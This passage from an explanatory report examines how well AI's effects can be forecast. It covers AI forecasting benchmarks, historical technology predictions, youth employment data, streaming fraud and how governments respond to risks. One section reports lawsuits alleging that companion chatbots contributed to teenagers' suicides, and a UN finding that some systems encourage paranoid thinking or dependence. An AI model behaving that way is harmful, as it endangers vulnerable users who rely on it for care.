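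Even people who worked on the same scenario can disagree. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He forecasts adoption separately, giving an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that capability.

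### Whether AI can forecast as well as people

AI might make forecasts clearer by producing better ones. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The score builds on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

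In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Months earlier, LEAP's superforecasters had expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, and LEAP's experts had expected it by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Those forecasts remain unresolved because AI systems have matched the human score but not clearly beaten it.

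"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is easier to achieve than showing that accuracy is equal. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024, on different questions, so it has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human score. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

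Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters are given the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) re-analysed 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 had scored worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Much of the measured skill on these questions may therefore consist of not making the market's forecast worse.

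Results from open competitions are consistent with the benchmark. Telling the Future (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. Its author, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated in July that the best systems were about six months behind the top professionals.

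On short-term questions, the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people. They are also much cheaper, so a ministry could ask for thousands of forecasts and update them daily. This doesn't show that AI can predict when AGI will arrive any better than people can. The benchmark's resolved questions are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was little guide to whose long-term views to trust.

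### Verdicts on the four tests

| Test | Capability over the next year or two | Long-term dates | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges narrow | Little sign of it | No | Little sign of it |
| Groups converge | Partly | No | Experts and superforecasters yes, public no |
| Forecasts prove calibrated | Often too slow, better for 2025 | Too early to tell | Short-term forecasts held, but were easy |
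| Revisions have no predictable direction | Failed until recently | Doubtful | Too few revisions |

Forecasts of near-term AI capability have the best record. Experts and superforecasters now give almost the same figures, and the one-year forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Most errors were in the same direction, and extending the recent trend would have avoided many of them. But measurements are less certain now that models are becoming too capable for the tests, so even a perfect extrapolation would leave a wide range of estimates.

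Long-term forecasts have not become clearer. The AI Futures Project, which gives the narrowest range, moved its dates later in 2025 and much earlier in 2026, and the LEAP panel's dates are still about twenty years later. AI researchers' dates have moved earlier in every survey, which suggests that they adjusted too slowly but does not show how much further their dates should move.

There are still few informative results against which to judge forecasts of AI's effects on society. AI revenue and the use of AI at work have exceeded forecasts, while GDP and employment have done roughly what nearly everyone expected. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy, so even perfect forecasts of capability would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

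Moving a forecast's dates earlier to make up for past errors is reasonable if the forecaster still assumes the slower trend from before 2024. Other forecasters have already adjusted, and some may have gone too far. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), for example, Ajeya Cotra replaced the forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's November figure, on a new set of tasks, was about 40 hours.

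## Why second-order effects are hard to anticipate

Many of AI's effects on society will be second-order, like the speed bumps installed after navigation apps send traffic down quiet streets. Several problems make such effects hard to foresee, and better tests of AI would solve few of them.

### Inventions, interactions and reactions

Some effects depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict such inventions in detail, because anyone who could fully describe one would already have invented it. A new invention can also prevent an effect that people expected. In the late 19th century, many people expected the telephone to become a broadcasting medium. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes a telephone newspaper that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893. It gained more than 6,000 subscribers,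 who could listen to news, stock prices and concerts at home. Radio, rather than the telephone, ended up meeting the demand for home entertainment.

Sectors also affect each other. If AI changes 20 sectors, a forecaster has 20 direct effects to study, but also 190 pairs of sectors that might interact and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations won't matter, but it is hard to know beforehand which will. For example, AI lets people write a polished job application in seconds. Employers who stop trusting applications might rely more on exams or personal recommendations, and schools might then change what they teach.

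Uncertainty builds up along a chain of effects. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance of happening, so a forecaster can find every step convincing and still be wrong about the final effect.

People may also react to the forecast itself. If medical students had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice and avoided radiology, the number of radiologists would have fallen even though AI had not replaced them. A forecast can prevent what it predicts, for example if a warning of mass unemployment leads a government to act in time. In principle, forecasters can allow for these reactions before they publish, but then they have to forecast the reactions too.

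### Merton and Collingridge

The sociologist Robert Merton analysed the general problem in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He identified five reasons why actions have results that nobody intended:

- **Ignorance:** people know too little, and learning more would take time and effort that they need for other things.
- **Error:** they misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
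- **Immediate interest:** they want the intended result so much that they ignore the others.
- **Basic values:** they feel bound to act whatever the consequences. Merton's example, from Max Weber, is that Protestant hard work and thrift produced wealth, which then weakened the ascetic way of life behind it.
- **The prediction itself:** Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and socialist campaigning based on such ideas helped workers to organise, which slowed the trend.

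More research can reduce ignorance and some errors. It does little when people act on immediate interest or basic values, because they could often have foreseen the consequences but did not weigh them. For example, a company racing to release a product may have a report on the risks that nobody in charge has read.

Merton's analysis covers deliberate action of any kind. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) applied similar reasoning to technology and described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible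 only once people have turned it into products and used them on a large scale.

Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to change later because of entrenched positions, competition, lead times and scale. For example, a city could easily have planned around trams in 1905, when it had few cars and little idea of what they would do. Fifty years later the effects of cars were obvious, but people had bought houses that they could only reach by car.

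The dilemma may be less strict than it sounds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds that it rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to steer a technology, and questions whether these still hold. It adds that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and looked for ways to keep technologies controllable. With AI, some things stay easy to change for much longer than others. A company can change its model's behaviour overnight, even after a billion people have started using it. It is much harder to reverse the decision to build a power station for a data centre once it is built, or the career choices of people who expected AI to take certain jobs.

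### How earlier forecasts fared

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues reviewed predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. Some of the business forecasts were very good. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell outlined a system of wires connecting homes and shops through a central office. The social forecasts were worse. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, though neither the system's developers nor law enforcement experts made that prediction.

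Pool was more troubled by how few serious forecasts of the telephone's social effects he could find. Those effects are hard to identify even in hindsight, and American Heritage quotes Pool's remark that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". For instance, the telephone helped people move to the suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical, because without it messengers would have filled the lifts.

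*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

The best-known review is Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, which covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, called very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one so bad that they wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for accuracy.

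About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication were getting better and cheaper, as they continued to do. The experts rated the forecasts of widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes among the best, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

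Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers other readings of that sentence but concludes that they probably did expect that share to come true.

Kahn and Wiener mainly listed devices and techniques, so their score does not show how well they foresaw social consequences. That score supports extrapolating AI capabilities, which also follow a sustained trend, but it does not support forecasts of how those capabilities will affect families or elections.

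*What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports the historian Jill Lepore's verdict that most of the machines forecast in a 1968 book now exist, but that most of them had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and control distant computers over a network almost as widespread as the telephone's, but admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world.

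Even a careful attempt to trace a technology's consequences can go wrong. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn examined how aviation would affect 21 areas of life, from religion to agriculture. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes his prediction that aviation would slightly reduce births. Ogburn reasoned that families had put off having children to afford a car and would do the same to afford an aircraft. The argument was plausible, but it depended on families buying aircraft, and very few ever did.

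These records suggest that people have predicted devices better than social consequences. But only Wise's review measured the difference directly, and Lepore's verdict is one historian's reading of one book. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, old forecasts are generally hard to score because they are often vague and seldom come with probabilities or a simple rule to compare them with. One forecast from 1964, for example, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts without defining reliable. Forecasts of social effects are probably harder to score than forecasts of machines, since it is easier to agree on whether a satellite exists than on whether it has brought people closer together.

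### Young workers, call centres and AI tutors

Even after an effect begins, people can disagree about whether it is happening and what is causing it. Youth employment is the clearest current example. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in different occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

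This does not mean that 19% of these jobs have disappeared. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from exposed to unexposed occupations. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of nearly 10%, although nobody has lost a job.

The cause is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out. The gap has since persisted after adjustments for interest rates and remote work, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the differences began before people widely used generative AI. They do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other studies have found similar effects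 on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) explains that AI can replace some workers while making others productive enough for firms to want more of them, and concludes that existing studies cannot determine the net effect. Asking companies may not settle the question either, because DG Trésor finds that some blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

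Canadian data show less sign of an AI effect. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find work.

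Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Hiring can fall while headcount stays level, if fewer people leave their jobs. Total employment can grow while people from one occupation take longer to find work. Disagreement about the causes is harder to resolve. If high interest rates reduced hiring, it should recover as rates fall. But if AI reduced it, a government that waits for a recovery will delay its response by several years.

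Even in call centres, where chatbots do much of the same work as staff, the effect on jobs may vary by country. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association said its contact-centre and business-process firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November. Both figures can be right, because the Philippine one covers more than call centres, and companies may be automating simple calls while moving the remaining work to cheaper countries. A correct forecast of decline across the industry could then still be wrong about the Philippines.

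Randomised trials avoid the problem of separating the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because researchers assign the AI at random. But three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 gave very different results.

| Trial | How students used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with a Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
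| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, which students seldom used | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, a US university | Access to a tutor built into courses taught by 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, while a loss of 0.37 moves the same student to about the 36th. Each result can be correct for its own setting. The trials differed in the students' ages, the software and the outcomes measured, as well as in whether a teacher led the sessions, so they don't establish that teacher-led sessions are what make AI tutors work. None of them could show what happens when a whole country adopts AI tutors and schools change their exams or hire fewer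 teachers in response.

### A full chain of effects in music streaming

Music streaming is a rare case where most of the chain of effects is already visible. AI generators let anyone make a song in minutes, and making and uploading it cost almost nothing. In October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

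People seldom listen to AI-generated music. It accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Typically, a fraudster uploads tracks and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties.

This fraud is profitable because streaming services usually put royalties into a common pool and divide it by each track's share of streams. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, the fake plays make up 1.7% of all streams and, without filtering, would take 1.7% of the pool from everyone else. A million fake plays are harder to notice when they are spread across 10,000 songs than when they all go to one unknown song. Fraudsters used to have to find those songs, but AI can now generate an almost unlimited supply.

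Deezer labels AI tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations, and lets users filter them out. The labels depend on software that detects AI music, so anyone who wants to avoid a label now has a reason to make tracks that the software misses.

Someone who correctly forecast in 2022 how good AI music would become would probably have expected it to compete with musicians for listeners. Some of that may still happen, but much of the early effect came through fraud that exploited streaming services' royalty formula, which has nothing to do with AI. If services instead paid each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played, a fake account could never bring in more than its own fee, and this fraud would mostly become unprofitable. To predict this, a forecaster would have had to know how streaming services pay people as well as how fast AI was improving.

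### What foresight methods can deliver

Scenarios are one of several methods governments have for thinking about consequences they cannot predict. Each scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to test plans against it. Kahn and Wiener, whom Muehlhauser quotes, explained that their "surprise-free" scenario might be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have much less than a 1% chance. They wanted to prepare policymakers for whatever future arrived. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly argues that a forecast can be successful without being accurate.

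A ministry can use the Government Office for Science's two scenarios, which have the same AI capabilities but different labour markets, to check whether its unemployment insurance would cope in both. It cannot learn from them how likely either scenario is, and a vivid story can easily seem more probable than it is.

Exercises in which officials act out their response to an invented event can reveal problems in the response even if the event never happens. In 2019, the US health department led an exercise, Crimson Contagion, about a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed confusion over which agencies were responsible for what, but finding the problem a few months before COVID-19 appeared did not ensure that anyone fixed it in time. Exercises also cover only events their organisers think of, so one about AI music in 2022 might have left out the automated listeners.

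Technology assessment offices study a technology's likely consequences for a legislature. An early National Academies report described important deficiencies in how the US government assessed technology, and Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. Such an office can show legislators who would gain or lose from a technology, what the evidence supports and which policies are available. It can also examine details that AI researchers might overlook, such as royalty rules. But thorough studies often take more than a year, and Collingridge's dilemma still applies. An early study has little evidence, and by the time a later one is finished there may be less left to change.

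Horizon scanning means searching systematically for early signs of change in sources such as patents, court cases and local news. It is meant to give earlier warning, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 signs really matter, and a scanning team flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It will flag 8 important signs and about 50 unimportant ones, so only about one flag in seven deserves a response. Continuous measurement can help sort them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main employment results every month, which should show sooner whether the gap is spreading to older workers.

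### Conditional and causal forecasts

Unlike these methods, a conditional forecast estimates how likely a consequence is if a given event happens. A government could ask, for example, how likely youth unemployment is to exceed 15% in 2030 if AI can do week-long office tasks by 2028. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still compare their answers, as the economists did with their three scenarios. Nobody can score the forecast, however, if the condition is never met.

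Governments usually want to know something else, namely what a policy would change. A conditional forecast can give a badly misleading answer to that question, because governments tend to adopt policies in response to problems. Suppose the job market has an even chance of being weak or strong, and a government is considering a training programme:

| | Weak job market | Strong job market |
|---|---|---|
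| Chance that the government starts the programme | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of high youth unemployment with the programme | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of high youth unemployment without it | 70% | 20% |

Suppose a government programme lowers the risk of high unemployment by 10 percentage points, whether the job market is weak or strong. An accurate conditional forecast could still give a 50% chance of high unemployment if the government starts the programme and 30% if it doesn't. The programme looks harmful because the government mostly starts it when the job market is weak.

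A causal forecast asks what would happen if the government started the programme regardless of the job market. Where Z stands for the conditions that affect both the policy and the outcome, it is:

P(outcome if we act) = sum over Z of P(outcome | action, Z) × P(Z)

In the example, this gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% with the programme and 45% without it, which correctly shows the benefit of 10 points. The calculation works only if Z includes every important condition of this kind. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to consider.

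AI forecasters could answer that many questions cheaply, and the best of them roughly match superforecasters on ordinary short-term questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and sometimes seemed to misunderstand what a condition was. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and they are preparing a better test. They also report that telling an AI to assume very fast AI progress does not work well, because the AI raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out what would follow.

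Causal forecasts are even harder to check, since nobody can observe both what happened with a policy and what would have happened without it. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to see how much the decision changed the odds of later events. They can then check whether an AI system confuses conditional questions with causal ones. Success in the game would be weaker evidence that a system can forecast the effects of real policies, because Freeciv has fixed rules and its players cannot invent anything its programmers left out.

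## Organised and reactive responses compared

People cannot foresee most of AI's indirect effects, so governments will often have to respond with incomplete or mistaken forecasts. In an organised response, they decide before the event who watches for a problem, who may act and what the plan is. In a reactive response, they design a measure after harm or disruption is visible. Most real responses mix the two.

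### Four stages

Organised and reactive responses both have four stages. Somebody notices a problem, the people involved agree on what it means, someone with authority decides what to do, and organisations carry out the decision. The response lag is the total time these stages take.

Governments lose time at the first stage when the people who see the evidence are not the people who have to act. An AI company, for example, may discover a dangerous capability months before any regulator hears of it. People are slow to agree when the evidence has several possible explanations, as with the fall in hiring of young workers.

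Decisions often have to wait for a legislature, but organisations also put off decisions they know are right. Gongora, in *AI threat calls for encryption overhaul*, says organisations respond to a colleague's work on stronger encryption by accepting that they must act, then asking whether it could wait a few more years. The last stage can take the longest if it involves writing technical standards or replacing equipment.

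| Case | Notice | Agree | Decide | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cryptography (US) | 1994 | 2016–2024 | 2022, brought forward in June 2026 | Main federal deadlines in 2030 and 2031 |
| Year-2000 repairs (US) | 1970s, widely from 1993 | Mid-1990s | 1998 for national coordination | Finished by the end of 1999 |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | By 2020 | 2021–2023 | 2024, postponed in 2026 | From December 2027 |
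| Chatbot safety law (California) | 2024 | 2025 | October 2025 | From January 2026 |
| US consumer-protection probe | By summer 2026 | Under way | – | – |

The organised responses in this table are the slower ones. California went through all four stages in about two years, while replacing cryptography will have taken 37. But finishing before the damage occurs matters more than speed, and California's response began only after a death.

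### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For instance, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but it can take an impractically long time to work out the primes from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve such problems efficiently. No such computer existed, so cryptographers had time to look for replacements.

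The US standards agency, NIST, asked for proposals for "post-quantum" cryptography in 2016 and published its first three main standards in August 2024. Cryptographers spent much of those eight years attacking each other's designs. In 2022 one of them broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. If NIST had chosen quickly, it might have recommended an insecure system for use across the internet.

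The US government first aimed to complete most of the switch by 2035. The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. They must use the new methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Each agency had 30 days to name a person in charge, and NIST must complete a trial on some of its own systems by the end of 2027.

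Then AI produced a threat the plan was not designed for. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

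Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, it told them to list everywhere they rely on vulnerable cryptography, put the new requirements into purchasing contracts and plan to replace hardware they cannot update. Much of this was already in official plans. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new purchases for these systems already had to support the new algorithms from 2027.

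The main government deadlines have not moved since the announcements. The US order came almost six months earlier and cites quantum computers as the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials already knew of any in June. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain kept its targets of 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everything else. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was valid and perhaps unexpected, but broadly "in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating".

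Preparation saved the most time at the second and third stages. Without it, a warning in December 2026 would have started a search for new algorithms that might have taken years. Instead, officials could tell organisations to bring forward changes they were already supposed to make. Whitehouse said about 70% of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. It is partly luck that the plan also helps against a different threat, because the AI-discovered weaknesses could have been in the new standards.

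The new standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind two of them. The attack is not a practical threat, but Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. The NSA therefore wants systems that can change algorithms again without new hardware, a property called cryptographic agility.

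The switch could still come too late for some data, because spies can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them when they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years and a working attack is z years away, an organisation is late when:

x + y > z

If a hospital needs five years to switch and must protect its records for 20 years, it is already late unless the attack is at least 25 years away. Organisations with such data have to act long before anyone can demonstrate the attack.

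### The year-2000 repairs

According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compared the switch to the year-2000 (Y2K) repairs because both involve changing an enormous amount of software. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated ages, interest or expiry dates.

Programmers warned about the year 2000 bug in the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. Unlike people replacing cryptography, they knew the exact deadline and could test a program by setting a computer's clock forward. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the US repairs in February 1998, and that October Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about faults. The Commerce Department estimated total US spending at about $100 billion.

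Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether that was because the repairs worked or because most of them were unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that there were also few serious problems in countries and small businesses that had done much less. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries often depended less on old computers, and that they benefited from corrected software that others had paid for.

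Some faults still occurred. A US military system for processing satellite intelligence failed for several days, and a computer at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These failures show that the problem was real, but not that every repair was worth its cost. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that many small organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. It is weaker evidence about large banks and power companies, because almost all of them made repairs, leaving few others to compare them with.

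If a government acts early against an AI risk and succeeds, nothing happens, so its critics can call the threat imaginary. The government may then find it harder to get money to prepare for the next threat.

### Deaths of young chatbot users

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death. Both lawsuits alleged that the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

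The response was then quick. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. That month, the mother from Florida also testified to the Senate, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In October, California's governor signed a law requiring companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, less than 15 months after the first lawsuit and about 22 months after the boy's death.

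Legislators agreed and decided faster than the EU usually does, presumably because grieving parents persuade them more than forecasts do. Most of the avoidable delay was at the first stage. The companies had records of the conversations, but no regulator routinely checked them for signs of danger, so the public learned of the problem through a lawsuit.

Reactive measures also tend to address the harm that has become visible. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a wider problem, including systems that encourage paranoid thinking and adults who become dependent on chatbots. It found that at least 24% of US adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship, although evidence that this is safe lags well behind their use. Reminders for children do not help most of these adults.

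A newer FTC investigation is broader. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, in a probe that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

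The FTC could start its probe without waiting for an AI law because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. Such broad powers are useful when nobody can predict the next problem. But the agency has to build a case against each company, and a danger that has not yet injured or misled any consumer is much harder to fit into these definitions. The probe has not yet shown that either company broke the law.

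### The EU AI Act

The EU tried to set rules for AI before most of its harms appeared. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during negotiations.

Most of the trouble came when the EU tried to implement the law. In November 2025, with the technical standards for high-risk systems running late, the Commission proposed a delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen insisted this was not a retreat and said the standards and guidelines had to be ready first. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

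The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. It moved the main date to December 2027 and gave AI built into products such as medical devices and toys an extra year, until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU postponed the Act's excessive demands without reducing them. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, since they paid for compliance earlier than competitors who guessed that the date would move. Companies may take the next deadline less seriously as a result.

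The same amendment contains a fast reactive measure, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added it after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The scandal peaked in January 2026 and the ban took effect that December. The Act's first eight bans, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, applied almost four years after the Commission proposed the law. Legislators could add a ninth in months because they already had a list of bans and an amendment in progress.

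The AI Act is therefore, in part, a better example of early planning than its delays suggest. It gave the EU a legal basis for acting quickly on a new harm. National Law Review reports that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office the power to inspect companies and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as certain violations continue. But people whose job or loan applications go through an AI system must wait until December 2027 for most of the protections the EU planned for them.

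### Prepared countries in the COVID-19 pandemic

A country can have plans, laboratories and legal powers and still respond badly. In October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how prepared they were for epidemics.

| Country | Preparedness rank, 2019 | Score out of 100 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
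| United States | 1 | 83.5 | About 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | About 1,100 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | About 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | About 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | Less than 1 |

These are selected examples, and the countries differ in much besides preparedness. New Zealand is an island country that could close its borders, and Vietnam has a younger population. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* covered 177 countries and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates up to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

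A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, however, found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. It adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that countries failed to report. Using excess deaths is important because poorly prepared countries often undercount deaths. The scores probably measure something useful, but they would have been a very poor guide to how the United States would perform.

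The difference between South Korea and the United States was largely in the last two stages. Both countries confirmed their first cases at almost the same time, in January 2020. South Korea had changed its law after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015 so that its regulator could approve tests quickly, and the regulator approved a company's test on 4 February. The US health agency's test kits were faulty, and the US regulator did not let other laboratories freely use their own tests until 29 February. The index had ranked the United States first for detecting epidemics early, but its excellent laboratories did not help much while rules kept them from testing.

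For AI, this is a reason to be cautious about counting plans, institutes or signed commitments as preparation. A better test is whether the people named in a plan have the authority to act when needed and have practised using it.

### What the UN panel reported in July 2026

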